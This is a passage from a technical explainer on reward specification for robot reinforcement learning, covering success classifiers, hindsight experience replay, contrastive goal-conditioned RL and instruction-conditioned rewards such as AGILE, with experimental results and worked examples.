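where p_θ is the learned model of the event and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of taking action a. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first part rewards the event and the second rewards less likely actions, which keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

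Fu and colleagues tested the loop on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a point moves through a small maze seen from above. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a goal 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target using camera images and joint readings. They supplied 1,000 success states for Maze, 500 for Ant and 10,000 for Pusher. They compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on the success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also trained agents on the true binary signal, 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

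| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier and ANY, the ant ended farther from the goal than it started. VICE did better than the true signal on Ant and Pusher, probably because its learned probabilities rise gradually near the goal and so work like a shaped reward. The Pusher result is more convincing because the Ant runs with the true signal varied widely. The true signal did better on Maze, where a random search finds the goal easily.

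These experiments needed far more success states than a user could reasonably photograph. The original algorithm also requires an action with each success state, and a photograph doesn't record actions.

### When successes count as failures

The loop labels everything the policy does as a negative, including its successes. Consider a plain classifier that ignores actions and trains on equal numbers of examples and policy states. Its ideal output for a state is

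D(s) = d₊(s) / ( d₊(s) + d_π(s) ),

where d₊(s) is the state's share of the success examples and d_π(s) its share of the policy's states. Suppose a certain view of the shelved mug makes up 10% of the examples. While the policy reaches it 0.1% of the time, it scores 0.99. Once the policy reaches it 10% of the time, it scores 0.5, and at 30% it scores 0.25. The mug is just as well shelved in each case, but the reward for shelving it has fallen.

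This problem does not always stop learning, because a failure that never appears among the examples still scores 0. The problem becomes serious when the network can memorise which images came from the user, which is easiest when there are only a few dozen photographs. The network can then score every image from the policy near 0, including successes, so the reward no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

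VICE's formula partly corrects for the problem by accounting for how likely the policy was to choose each action. In theory, p_θ then converges to the true event probability. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction leaves out how often the policy visits each state, so the negatives remain biased. AGILE, an instruction-following method, uses a different remedy and leaves the policy's highest-scoring states out of the negatives.

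Singh and colleagues make memorisation harder with *mixup*, which trains the classifier on blends of two images and their labels. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7, so the classifier's output changes gradually between failure and success images. In their simulations, mixup greatly improved results on opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly worsened them on pushing a mug.

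### Asking the user about a few states

A user who can photograph a success can also judge whether an image shows one, and Singh and colleagues use this to reduce the number of examples needed. At fixed intervals, their system shows the user the image that has scored highest for success since the last query and asks whether the task is done. If the user says yes, the system adds the image to the success examples.

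The usual advice in active learning is to ask about the cases where the classifier is least certain. The team tried this, and it worked poorly. The classifier needs to avoid false positives, which by definition have high scores, but it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. Most states are also obvious failures, so questions about them would waste the user's time.

They tested the method on a real robot arm with seven joints that received only camera images. For each task, the user supplied 80 images of successful outcomes and then answered 25 to 75 questions. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

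| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions | Questions and training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 25 in about 90 minutes |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 in about 4 hours |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 75 in about 3 hours |

Ten trials is a small test, but the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The bookshelf task also shows that a set of examples can represent several acceptable outcomes, which a single goal image can't. The shelf had several empty slots, the examples showed books in different ones, and the robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started.

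The questions only partly solve the labelling problem. A confirmed success joins the positives, but the same image remains among the negatives, because VICE uses all recorded states as negatives. In the mug task, though, the image would be one of about 80 positives and one of about 6,200 negatives, so if each training batch draws equally from both sets, it would appear about 75 times as often with the correct label.

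### Recursive classification

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, dropped the separate reward model. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains a single classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the task will be done at a randomly drawn future step if the agent takes action a in state s. Nearer steps are more likely to be drawn. The agent can then choose actions with a high C.

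In standard reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the odds C/(1 − C) take the place of the value:

C(s_t, a_t) / (1 − C(s_t, a_t)) = (1 − γ) p(e_t = 1 | s_t) + γ E[ C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) / (1 − C(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})) ]

The term (1 − γ) p(e_t = 1 | s_t) acts as the reward, but the algorithm never computes it. It trains C towards 1 on the success examples and towards γw/(1 + γw) on each step from the agent's own experience, where w is the odds C/(1 − C) at the next step. If C is 0.4 at the next step, w is 0.67, and with γ = 0.99 the target for the current step is about 0.40. Over many updates, high predictions near a success spread back to the steps that lead there, so a state on the way to success no longer gets the label 0 just because the policy visited it.

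There is a deeper problem that no algorithm can remove, because success examples alone do not determine how likely each state is to be a success. By Bayes' rule,

p(e = 1 | s) = p_U(s | e = 1) · p_U(e = 1) / p_U(s),

where p_U(s) is how often the user visited state s. Suppose 90 of 100 photographs show a mug on the upper shelf and 10 show one on the lower shelf. If the user tried the upper shelf nine times as often, both shelves are equally good. If the user tried both equally often, the upper shelf is nine times as likely to count as a success. The photographs are the same in both cases.

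The standard method assumes that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's recorded experience. This can go wrong when the user and the agent have different bodies. A person tends to put things away at eye level, while a small robot spends more time near the floor, so the robot would infer that high shelves are better. Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a cautious version that assumes the least favourable distribution of user visits, p_U. The best policy under this assumption tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest ones, so it still works if some are mislabelled.

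With 200 success examples per task, recursive classification outperformed earlier methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. No other method made any progress on some tasks, including hammering a nail. Recursive classification also learned from images to reach objects of sizes that did not appear in the examples. But the classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the method performed poorly on image versions of the harder tasks.

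SQIL, an even simpler method, gives a reward of 1 to the example states and 0 to every state the agent visits, without training a classifier. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it made progress on only the two easiest of the seven tasks. But in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) later found that SQIL almost always outperformed recursive classification. They had added inputs such as recent frames to some tasks, but recursive classification did no better when they ran its original code unchanged. The ranking of these methods evidently depends a good deal on implementation.

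Ablett and colleagues also found a form of exploitation that doesn't involve a learned reward. The agent can overestimate the long-term value of unfamiliar states, and its policy then steers it toward them. In their block-stacking task, the agent tried to grasp both blocks at once. They added a penalty that applies whenever a state's estimated value exceeds the average value of the success examples, since no state should be valued more highly than success itself. They also supplied examples of reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing, and had the agent practise these simpler steps. With 50 examples per task, a real arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, while plain SQIL learned neither.

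### Rewarding states that are still uncertain

A classifier can also be too confident that every state visited so far is a failure. The Robohub blog post *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) gives the example of a maze in which an agent must zigzag from one corner to the opposite one. A fully trained classifier gives 0 to every state the agent has visited, so the reward doesn't guide the agent in any direction. Smoothing the classifier makes the reward rise near the goal, but the agent can then get stuck just across a wall from the goal, where the reward is higher than anywhere else it can easily reach.

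Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, instead make the reward depend on how uncertain the classifier should be. To score a state s, they train the classifier twice, once with s added as a success and once with s added as a failure. The reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀),

where p₁ is the success probability that the first version gives to s, and p₀ is the failure probability that the second version gives to it. If s is unlike anything in the data, either label is easy to fit, both numbers are near 1 and the reward is about 0.5. If s resembles many known failures, the classifier can't easily fit it as a success. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.99, the reward is 0.09.

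When every state is separate and the classifier can't generalise between them, the formula reduces to counting:

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where G is the number of times s appears among the examples and N the number of times the policy has visited it. An unvisited state outside the examples gets 1/2, and after 98 visits it gets 1/100, so the agent moves on to new places. But a success state with G = 4 and N = 94 gets only 5/100, less than an unexplored state. Li and colleagues limit this effect by training on equal numbers of examples and policy states. Even then, a state equally common in both sets scores 1/2, the same as one the agent has never seen.

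In practice the network generalises, and states near the goal tend to get higher rewards than equally unfamiliar states elsewhere. In simulation, MURAL solved two mazes, three arm tasks, a four-legged walking task and a robotic hand task, and it learned faster than VICE. Training two classifiers for every state would have been too slow, at about four hours per 1,000 steps. MURAL instead uses meta-learning, which prepares a network so that a single small update approximates full retraining. This made the predictions around 400 times faster.

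### Success classifiers in current robot learning

Several recent systems for real robots have returned to a fixed classifier, with better negative examples and a person supervising. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, offers both a fixed classifier and VICE. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds on SERL, using fixed classifiers trained on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images per task. An operator collects these images in about five minutes by steering the robot, and adds more if the classifier makes mistakes. Accuracy generally exceeds 95%, though labeling every image a failure would give 83% on this mix of images.

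After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots had a 100% success rate on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer. But each policy also learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on most tasks an operator corrected the robot during training. The corrections may have helped keep the policy away from states where the classifier was unreliable, so these results don't show that a fixed classifier is safe for a robot learning alone.

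Others have adopted this method. *HACTS* (2025) uses the same numbers of images to teach a robot to close a bin. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trains robots on industrial assembly and gives a reward of 1 only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. Both papers also use demonstrations.

*GroundedDream* (2026) uses success classifiers to reward policies that practise in a learned world simulation. It uses 2,000 trajectories to train the classifiers and 500 to set the success threshold. On held-out simulator videos, the classifiers judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly. They missed only 8 of the 276 successes but accepted 24 of the 224 failures, a false-positive rate of about 11%. False positives matter most early in training, when successes are rare. If a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts and the error rates stay the same, only about a third of the attempts that earn the reward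 are real successes.

Overall accuracy does not show this, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) recommends reporting what share of the failures recorded as successes a detector catches. The developer of a success classifier could similarly report the share of all failures that the classifier rejects, which was 89% in the GroundedDream test.

A system that can tell which of its finished attempts succeeded can learn from those successes instead of treating all of its own behaviour as failure. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) adds a reward for staying close to the agent's past successes and away from its past failures. This speeds up learning, and in deterministic environments it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The method still needs a reliable outcome signal and at least an occasional success.

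General-purpose models may make it unnecessary to train a separate classifier for each task. In *TOPReward* (2026), a pretrained vision-language model given no success labels scored a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time. But *CriticHack* (2026) found that a current reward model's success test accepted 89% of attempts that handled the wrong object and only 73% of real successes. A small classifier trained on data from the actual workspace is still a reasonable choice for a single task that demands precision.

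### Choosing examples and negatives

Between 50 and 200 success examples is a sensible starting point. In Ablett and colleagues' simulations, which supplied object positions instead of images, cutting the examples from 200 to 100 made little difference. With only 10, performance dropped sharply on a precise insertion task, but on a stacking task it was still well above that of the other methods. Learning from images can take more examples, but starting with a network already trained on other images reduces the number, and so does asking the user questions.

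The variety of the examples matters as much as their number. They should differ in everything irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, the position of the arm and the exact place on the shelf. If the user always moves the arm out of the way before taking a photo, the classifier may learn that an empty foreground means success. Luo and colleagues crop their images to the area of interest, which removes some of these false clues.

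Examples of results also don't specify how the agent should achieve them. In one simulated task, Ablett and colleagues saw policies throw the hammer at the nail. If the method matters, the user needs another way to specify it, such as a formula or a penalty.

Images from a random policy are easy to collect as negatives, but they are too easy to tell apart from successes because a random policy rarely gets the mug near the shelf. Near misses are more useful, such as the mug held just above the shelf, the mug on its side, and most importantly the mug on the shelf beside a broken glass. Without examples of broken glasses, the classifier can separate successes from failures by the mug's position alone and ignore the glasses. During training, an engineer should regularly check the policy's highest-scoring states and add the false positives to the negatives. The engineer should also move any real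 successes from the negatives to the positives.

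## Rewarding an agent for reaching a given goal state

A classifier trained on success examples has to learn what fifty photographs have in common. A user can avoid this by supplying a single goal state instead. Training is also easier with goal states, because any state the agent reaches by accident can serve as a goal, so a failed attempt at one goal can be reused as a successful attempt at reaching a different state.

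### Policies and values that take a goal as input

A *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | s, g) receives the goal g along with the current state s, so a single network can learn to put the mug in many different places. The goal doesn't have to describe the whole state. An engineer chooses a function m that extracts the relevant part of a state, here the mug's position m(s), and a tolerance, such as 5 centimetres. Let S_g be the set of states that satisfy the goal. As *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) defines it, the reward for arriving in state s′ is

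R(s′, g) = 1 if s′ is in S_g, and 0 otherwise.

The value function V(s, g) is the expected return from state s when the agent pursues goal g, and Q(s, a, g) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a. Training maximises the return averaged over goals and trajectories.

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is learning. The algorithm transferred knowledge between goals and outperformed standard Q-learning in a moderately large artificial environment. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single value function, V(s, g), that generalises over states and goals. They represented the state and the goal as separate vectors and estimated the value from the two. An agent could then estimate values for goals it had never pursued.

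### Hindsight experience replay

Generalising between goals doesn't help if the agent never reaches any of them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a randomly chosen pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will practically never get a reward. The paper's method, HER, stores each attempt a second time, as if the goal had been a state that the agent did reach.

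Suppose the robot arm has 50 steps to put the mug at position g on the shelf. It pushes the mug along the table instead, and the mug comes to rest at step 40 at position g′. HER subtracts 1 from the reward above, so a step earns 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere. It then works as follows:

1. The arm acts with goal g and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s₅₀. This gives 50 transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state.
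2. The algorithm stores all 50 transitions with goal g. The mug never reached the shelf, so every reward is −1.
3. It reads off the mug's final position, g′ = m(s₅₀), and stores a second copy of all 50 transitions with g′ in place of g.
4. It recomputes the rewards in this copy. The 11 transitions that end in s₄₀ to s₅₀ have the mug at g′ and get 0. The other 39 get −1 (ignoring the tolerance, which might add a few successes).
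5. It trains Q and the policy on random batches drawn from these 100 transitions and from earlier attempts.

The version that worked best chooses new goals separately for each transition, from the mug's later positions in the same attempt. For the transition at step 20, the new goals might be the mug's positions at steps 24, 31, 38 and 47. With four new goals per transition, the algorithm stores 250 transitions instead of 100.

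Relabelling is sound because the goal affects which action the policy chooses but not what the action does. If the arm pushes the mug left, the mug moves the same way whatever the goal was. The stored transition is therefore valid data for any goal, once a program recomputes the reward. Because the policy chose its actions for g rather than g′, the learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy from another policy's actions. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) also assumes that each goal has a binary reward and that a known function gives the unique goal that each state achieves.

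This argument doesn't fully hold when outcomes are partly random, because HER picks the new goal after seeing how the attempt ended. If a thrown mug lands in a random place, every copy relabelled with that place records a throw that hit its target. The agent can then overestimate how accurately it throws.

On the bit-flipping problem, HER raised the largest solvable size from 13 bits to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested it on a simulated arm with seven joints that had to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box into the air. The underlying algorithm solved none of these tasks alone but nearly mastered all three with HER. The lifting policy also worked on a real robot, in 2 of 5 trials at first and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noisy position estimates. To make lifting easier to learn, the team began half of the training attempts from a recorded state with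 the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER) also tried dense rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, but the agent solved no task with any of them, even when trained with HER. Such rewards penalise clumsy pushes, and in some runs the agent learned not to touch the box at all.

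HER still depends on the agent affecting the object by chance. If the arm never touches the mug, the mug ends where it started, and every relabelled transition counts as a success that took no skill. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), where the paper appeared, worried that the method would rarely apply without a great deal of insight into the task. For example, a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal would first need help to reach the ball.

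### Distance in a learned representation

HER also needs the mug's coordinates, and a real robot often has only images. Comparing an image with the goal photograph pixel by pixel works badly, since a change in lighting alters every pixel while the mug covers only a few. An engineer can instead train an encoder that turns each image into a vector. Let d(s, g) be the distance between the vectors for the current image and the goal image. If each step earns the reduction in distance, d(sₜ, g) − d(sₜ₊₁, g), the intermediate terms cancel as they do in reward shaping, and the undiscounted total is

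d(s₀, g) − d(s_T, g).

An attempt's total therefore depends only on how close it starts and ends, so the encoder determines what the robot learns.

*VIP* (value-implicit pre-training, 2022) trains an encoder entirely on videos of people. The training makes distances between encoded frames reflect the order of events over long stretches of video and change smoothly from frame to frame. The encoder then supplies rewards for unseen robot tasks, and it did considerably better than earlier pretrained encoders in a wide range of experiments. The reward requires no demonstrations, though the policies trained on real robots learned from a handful of recorded trajectories.

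### The expected number of steps

Physical distance can also mislead. A mug held 3 centimetres below the shelf is close to its goal, but the arm might need 60 steps to bring it around the edge. If the mug starts 30 centimetres in front of the shelf, the arm might need only 15. *Temporal distance* is the expected number of steps to the goal. If the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, with no discounting, the value function equals the negative of the temporal distance.

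Temporal distance depends on direction, since knocking a glass off a shelf takes one step and restoring it may be impossible. It still satisfies the triangle inequality, because the quickest route from A to C can't take longer than the quickest route through B. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) builds the triangle inequality into the value function.

Many of these methods assume that actions have predictable outcomes. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data, tests this assumption with a maze containing teleporters. Each teleporter sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. A method that counts lucky outcomes as reliable will keep using the teleporters. QRL reached 86% of its goals in an ordinary maze of the same size, but only 4% in the maze with teleporters. Goal-conditioned implicit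 value learning (GCIVL), which doesn't build in temporal distances in this way, reached 45% in both.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

A third possibility is to estimate how likely the agent is to reach the goal. Imagine looking at an attempt at a random later step, with nearer steps more likely, as in recursive classification. The probability of finding the agent in state g after it takes action a in state s is

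p(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ P(sₜ₊ₖ = g | sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where k runs from 1 upwards and P is a probability density if states vary continuously. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is the Q-function for a reward of 1 − γ times the probability that the next state is g. The definition needs no tolerance or measure of distance. It also favours staying at the goal, because p(g | s, a) rises with the time spent there.

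Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, estimates this quantity without ever computing the reward. It takes a state and action from a recorded attempt and pairs them with a state g⁺ from later in the same attempt. It also pairs them with a state g⁻ drawn at random from the recordings. A *critic* f(s, a, g) learns to tell the true future from the random state by maximising

E[ log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))) ],

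where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the critic's output into a probability. The critic is the inner product φ(s, a) · ψ(g) of two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal.

By the same reasoning as for success classifiers, the ideal probability that g is the true future is p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)), where p(g) is how often g appears among the random states. This means that

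f*(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ).

Suppose the mug is on the shelf in 2% of the random states, in 10% of the futures that follow lifting it, and in 1% of those that follow pushing it away. The critic's ideal output is log 5 ≈ 1.6 for lifting and log 0.5 ≈ −0.7 for pushing. Since p(g) is the same for both actions, the action with the higher f is more likely to lead to the goal. The policy is trained to choose that action.

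The probabilities describe the average behaviour of the policies that collected the data, whatever goals they were pursuing. An action can therefore score low because past policies rarely followed it with good ones. To correct this, the method alternates between training and collecting data, but Eysenbach and colleagues proved convergence only for a version that discards some of the training examples.

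Later versions often use the InfoNCE loss, in which the critic picks the true future state out of N candidates. Some also replace the inner product. For example, *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the negative distance between the two vectors. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023), both the current state and the goal are camera images. *PRTS* (2026), which uses a contrastive critic in a robot system, points out that the critic learns from states that actually occurred, so it avoids the errors that build up when a value function learns from its own predictions.

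### Learning from a single hard goal

Contrastive learning can also lead an agent to explore. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot one observation of a goal, such as a block in the far bin, and had it pursue that goal in every attempt. It received no reward, demonstrations or easier goals. A random policy had no success in 600,000 attempts at each of the three robot tasks. The contrastive agent first put the lid on a box after 3,197 attempts on average, moved a block between bins after 9,329 and inserted a peg after 15,895. Long before it first succeeded, it learned to move its hand, then push the object, then pick it up.

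The method did better than the same algorithm with a human-chosen range of easy and hard goals, and better than a standard algorithm with a dense reward. Although the agent only acted towards the one goal, its policy trained on many goals drawn from its recorded experience, and it did worse without them. Exploration also failed when one large network replaced the inner product.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu et al., 2025) explains why this works. Under a simplifying assumption, the policy behaves as if its reward in state s were ψ(s) · ψ(g), the similarity between the learned vectors for s and the goal g. At first, the vectors for all states are similar to the goal's. Training lowers the similarity for states visited in failed attempts, so the agent moves on to new ones. Once it finds the goal, similarity rises along the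 successful path. The effect does not need neural networks, since it also appeared with a table that stored one vector per state. Storing a single similarity score for each pair of states instead took about 100 times as much experience.

This similarity can mislead the agent. When the team gave a patch of a maze the goal's vector, the agent often detoured through the patch, even on attempts that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided it and found another route. An engineer could use this to keep a robot out of an area, but an area that resembles the goal by accident could also attract the robot.

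### Deeper networks, recorded data and contact

Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with 4 to 64 layers, and up to 1,024 on the hardest mazes. The agents learned without demonstrations or rewards. Each agent's score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near its goal. Deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times as high as 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as high in some long mazes and over 50 times as high on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Scores often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal when its network had 4 layers and walked there when it had 16.

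In one maze, the 4-layer critic seemed to rely on straight-line distance and gave high values to places separated from the goal by a wall. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path around the wall. Depth also improved exploration, and both effects mattered, since a deep network trained on data collected by a shallow network did as poorly as a shallow one. Preliminary tests on OGBench, where the data are fixed in advance, gave little evidence that depth helped.

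OGBench has 85 datasets, and its goals are complete states. Park and colleagues tested six methods, and the table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal for four of them. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) uses a high-level policy to choose subgoals for a low-level policy.

| Task | Contrastive | QRL | HIQL | GCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 16 | 14 | 65 | 0 |
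| The same, from images | 47 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Moving one cube with an arm | 19 | 5 | 15 | 53 |
| Rearranging four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method was best on every task, so success in mazes is weak evidence that a method will work for a robot arm. The data also came from competent controllers. Noisy expert policies walked to random places in these mazes, and a scripted policy moved the cubes at random. The data therefore contains the skills that the test goals require, although it doesn't include demonstrations of those goals.

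Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, offer one reason contrastive methods have trouble with objects. A walking robot's actions always affect its own position, but an arm's actions affect a mug only during contact. Few of the sampled futures fall near the moment of contact, so the critic learns little about it, and any error there carries into predictions about everything after it. They therefore sample true futures more often from moments when the gripper is near the object.

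In simulation, this raised success at picking up and placing an object from 27% to 57%, but success at inserting a peg barely changed (43% and 44%). A standard algorithm with HER succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on these and two similar tasks. On a real air hockey table, a robot trained only in simulation hit 12 of 20 goals, compared with 5 for standard contrastive learning. The method requires the positions of the gripper and the object and roughly how close they are at contact, information that a camera doesn't provide without further work.

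### What a goal state fixes and what it leaves open

All of these methods assume that a state can represent what the user wants. A photograph of the mug on the shelf also specifies the lighting, the pose of the arm and the position of everything else in view, most of which the user doesn't care about. Suppose the mug is 10 centimetres from its place in the photograph and a bowl is 30 centimetres from its own. The combined distance is √(10² + 30²) ≈ 32. Putting only the mug in place reduces this to 30, while putting only the bowl in place reduces it to 10. An agent rewarded for reducing the combined distance therefore gains far more from moving the bowl, which the user never meant to include in the goal.

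A goal state can also leave out things the user does care about. The photograph may show unbroken glasses, but it doesn't cover a glass outside the frame and, like success examples, doesn't specify the method. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' pushing task, the simulator allowed objects to overlap slightly, and the agent learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces pushed it out onto the target. Checking the final state could not have caught this because the box did reach its goal, so the team added a penalty for overlap. In Liu and colleagues' bin task, agents trained from different random starting points learned either to place the block gently or to flick it across. Both methods achieve the goal, but only gentle placement would be acceptable for a mug.

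Finally, a single goal state can't express a relation such as "on any empty shelf". A goal photograph shows the object on one particular shelf, which may be full tomorrow. Averaging the coordinates of two acceptable places doesn't help either, because the midpoint may be in mid-air.

One reply is to use a set of states as the goal. HER already allows this, because a goal can be any condition that a program can check. For "any empty shelf", the agent could list the empty shelves, estimate its chance of reaching each one and choose the best. It would still need a detector for "empty", as it would with a logical formula. A contrastive critic also needs a correction, because its output depends on p(g), how common each goal is in the recordings. Suppose the arm has a 6% chance of reaching the upper shelf and the mug is there in 12% of the recordings, while the lower shelf has a 2% chance and appears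 in 1%. The critic scores the lower shelf higher (log 2 against log 0.5), although the arm is three times as likely to reach the upper one. Adding log p(g) back fixes the comparison but requires an estimate of p(g). A set of success examples would avoid having to list the acceptable states.

Another response is to apply a mask that keeps only the relevant part of the state. The function m does this when it extracts the mug's position, and OGBench offers a version of its tasks with such reduced goals. This mask removes the lighting and the bowl, but it also removes the glasses, so the agent has no reason to leave them intact. Someone still has to decide which details matter, although using a photograph as the goal was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

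The third reply is to learn which details matter. An encoder trained on the order of events tends to ignore variation unrelated to time, such as camera noise. Lighting is harder to exclude, because if it stays constant during each attempt but differs between attempts, a contrastive critic can match a state with its true future by the lighting alone. Drawing the random states from the same attempt removes this clue. But even a perfect model of how states lead to one another doesn't contain the user's preferences, such as whether the position of the mug or the bowl matters.

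It is also unclear how much behaviour improves with better representations. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons changed both the representation and the way of learning it, so they can't show which made the difference.

A goal state is therefore most useful when the user wants an object in a particular place and the system can measure where it is. A masked goal for the mug's position would be enough, but the glasses would still need a separate penalty or formula.

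## Learning what instructions mean from paired outcomes

A goal state or a set of success examples describes one task, but a household robot would receive thousands of instructions, and photographing fifty results for each is impractical. An engineer can instead train one reward model that takes the instruction as input, using sentences paired with finished states. The pairs might include "put the mug on the shelf" with a photograph of a mug on a shelf, and "put the bowl in the sink" with one of a bowl in a sink. If the model learns what each word means, it can also score results for "put the bowl on the shelf", which was not among its training pairs.

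The alternative to learning what instructions mean is to write a program that checks whether each possible instruction has been carried out. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The program would have to accept an L in any position and orientation, even with blue blocks around it. The paper's method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), learns the check from examples.

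### How AGILE works

AGILE trains two networks together. The policy receives an image of the current state and an instruction c, and chooses an action. The *discriminator* D(c, s) estimates the probability that state s satisfies c. It learns by minimising the loss

L = E_examples[ −log D(c, g) ] + E_policy[ −log(1 − D(c, s)) ].

The first average is over the user's pairs of an instruction and a goal state g. The second is over states the policy recently visited, each paired with the instruction the policy was following. A score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss for one of the user's examples, but 2.3 for one of the policy's states.

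The policy's reward at each step is

r = 1 if D(c, s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Like VICE, AGILE treats the policy's own states as negative examples, so it labels the policy's successes as failures. Because of the threshold, the reward drops straight to zero when a real success scores below 0.5.

AGILE therefore ranks the policy's states by score and uses only the lowest-scoring share, ρ, as negatives, because the highest-scoring states are probably successes. Each training batch has 128 examples and 128 negatives, so with ρ = 25% the algorithm draws 512 of the policy's states and discards 384.

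The best value of ρ depends on how much time a good policy spends in success states. Suppose an agent reaches its goal after 8 steps of a 30-step episode and stays there for the other 22. If the discriminator ranks every failure below every success, the lowest 25% of states are all failures. Keeping the lowest 50% as negatives gives 8 failures and 7 successes, so almost half the negatives have the wrong label. In the experiments, performance stayed stable with 25%. Larger shares gave faster learning at first, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

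Discarding high-scoring states can also remove near misses and exploits. If a policy found states wrongly scored as successes and spent less than 75% of its time in them, the rule could discard them all and never correct the error. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that keeping too small a share of states removes the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the share for each task.

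### Results in a grid world

The team tested AGILE on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent picks up and moves coloured blocks. The first task had 990 instructions, such as to put a red circle above a blue square. A formal grammar generated these instructions, so they were not ordinary English. An episode counted as a success if its final state satisfied the instruction.

AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. The same learning algorithm reached 99.9% when it received the true reward and was also trained to predict rewards. Without the prediction task, it learned more slowly than AGILE. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that early mistakes by AGILE's reward model helped. The model's false-positive rate was 20% to 50% in the first 20 million steps, which made the reward easier to get while the agent rarely succeeded.

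AGILE needed a lot of data. It reached about 60% with 8,000 examples, about eight per instruction, and its best results took about 130,000. A person taking one photograph a minute would need more than 130 hours to produce 8,000 examples.

AGILE did as well on the 10% of instructions held out of training as on the rest. But the held-out instructions almost certainly combined words that had appeared in training, and the network's structure followed the grammar of the instructions. A more general network that processed each instruction as a plain sequence of words reached 97.5% on the full task.

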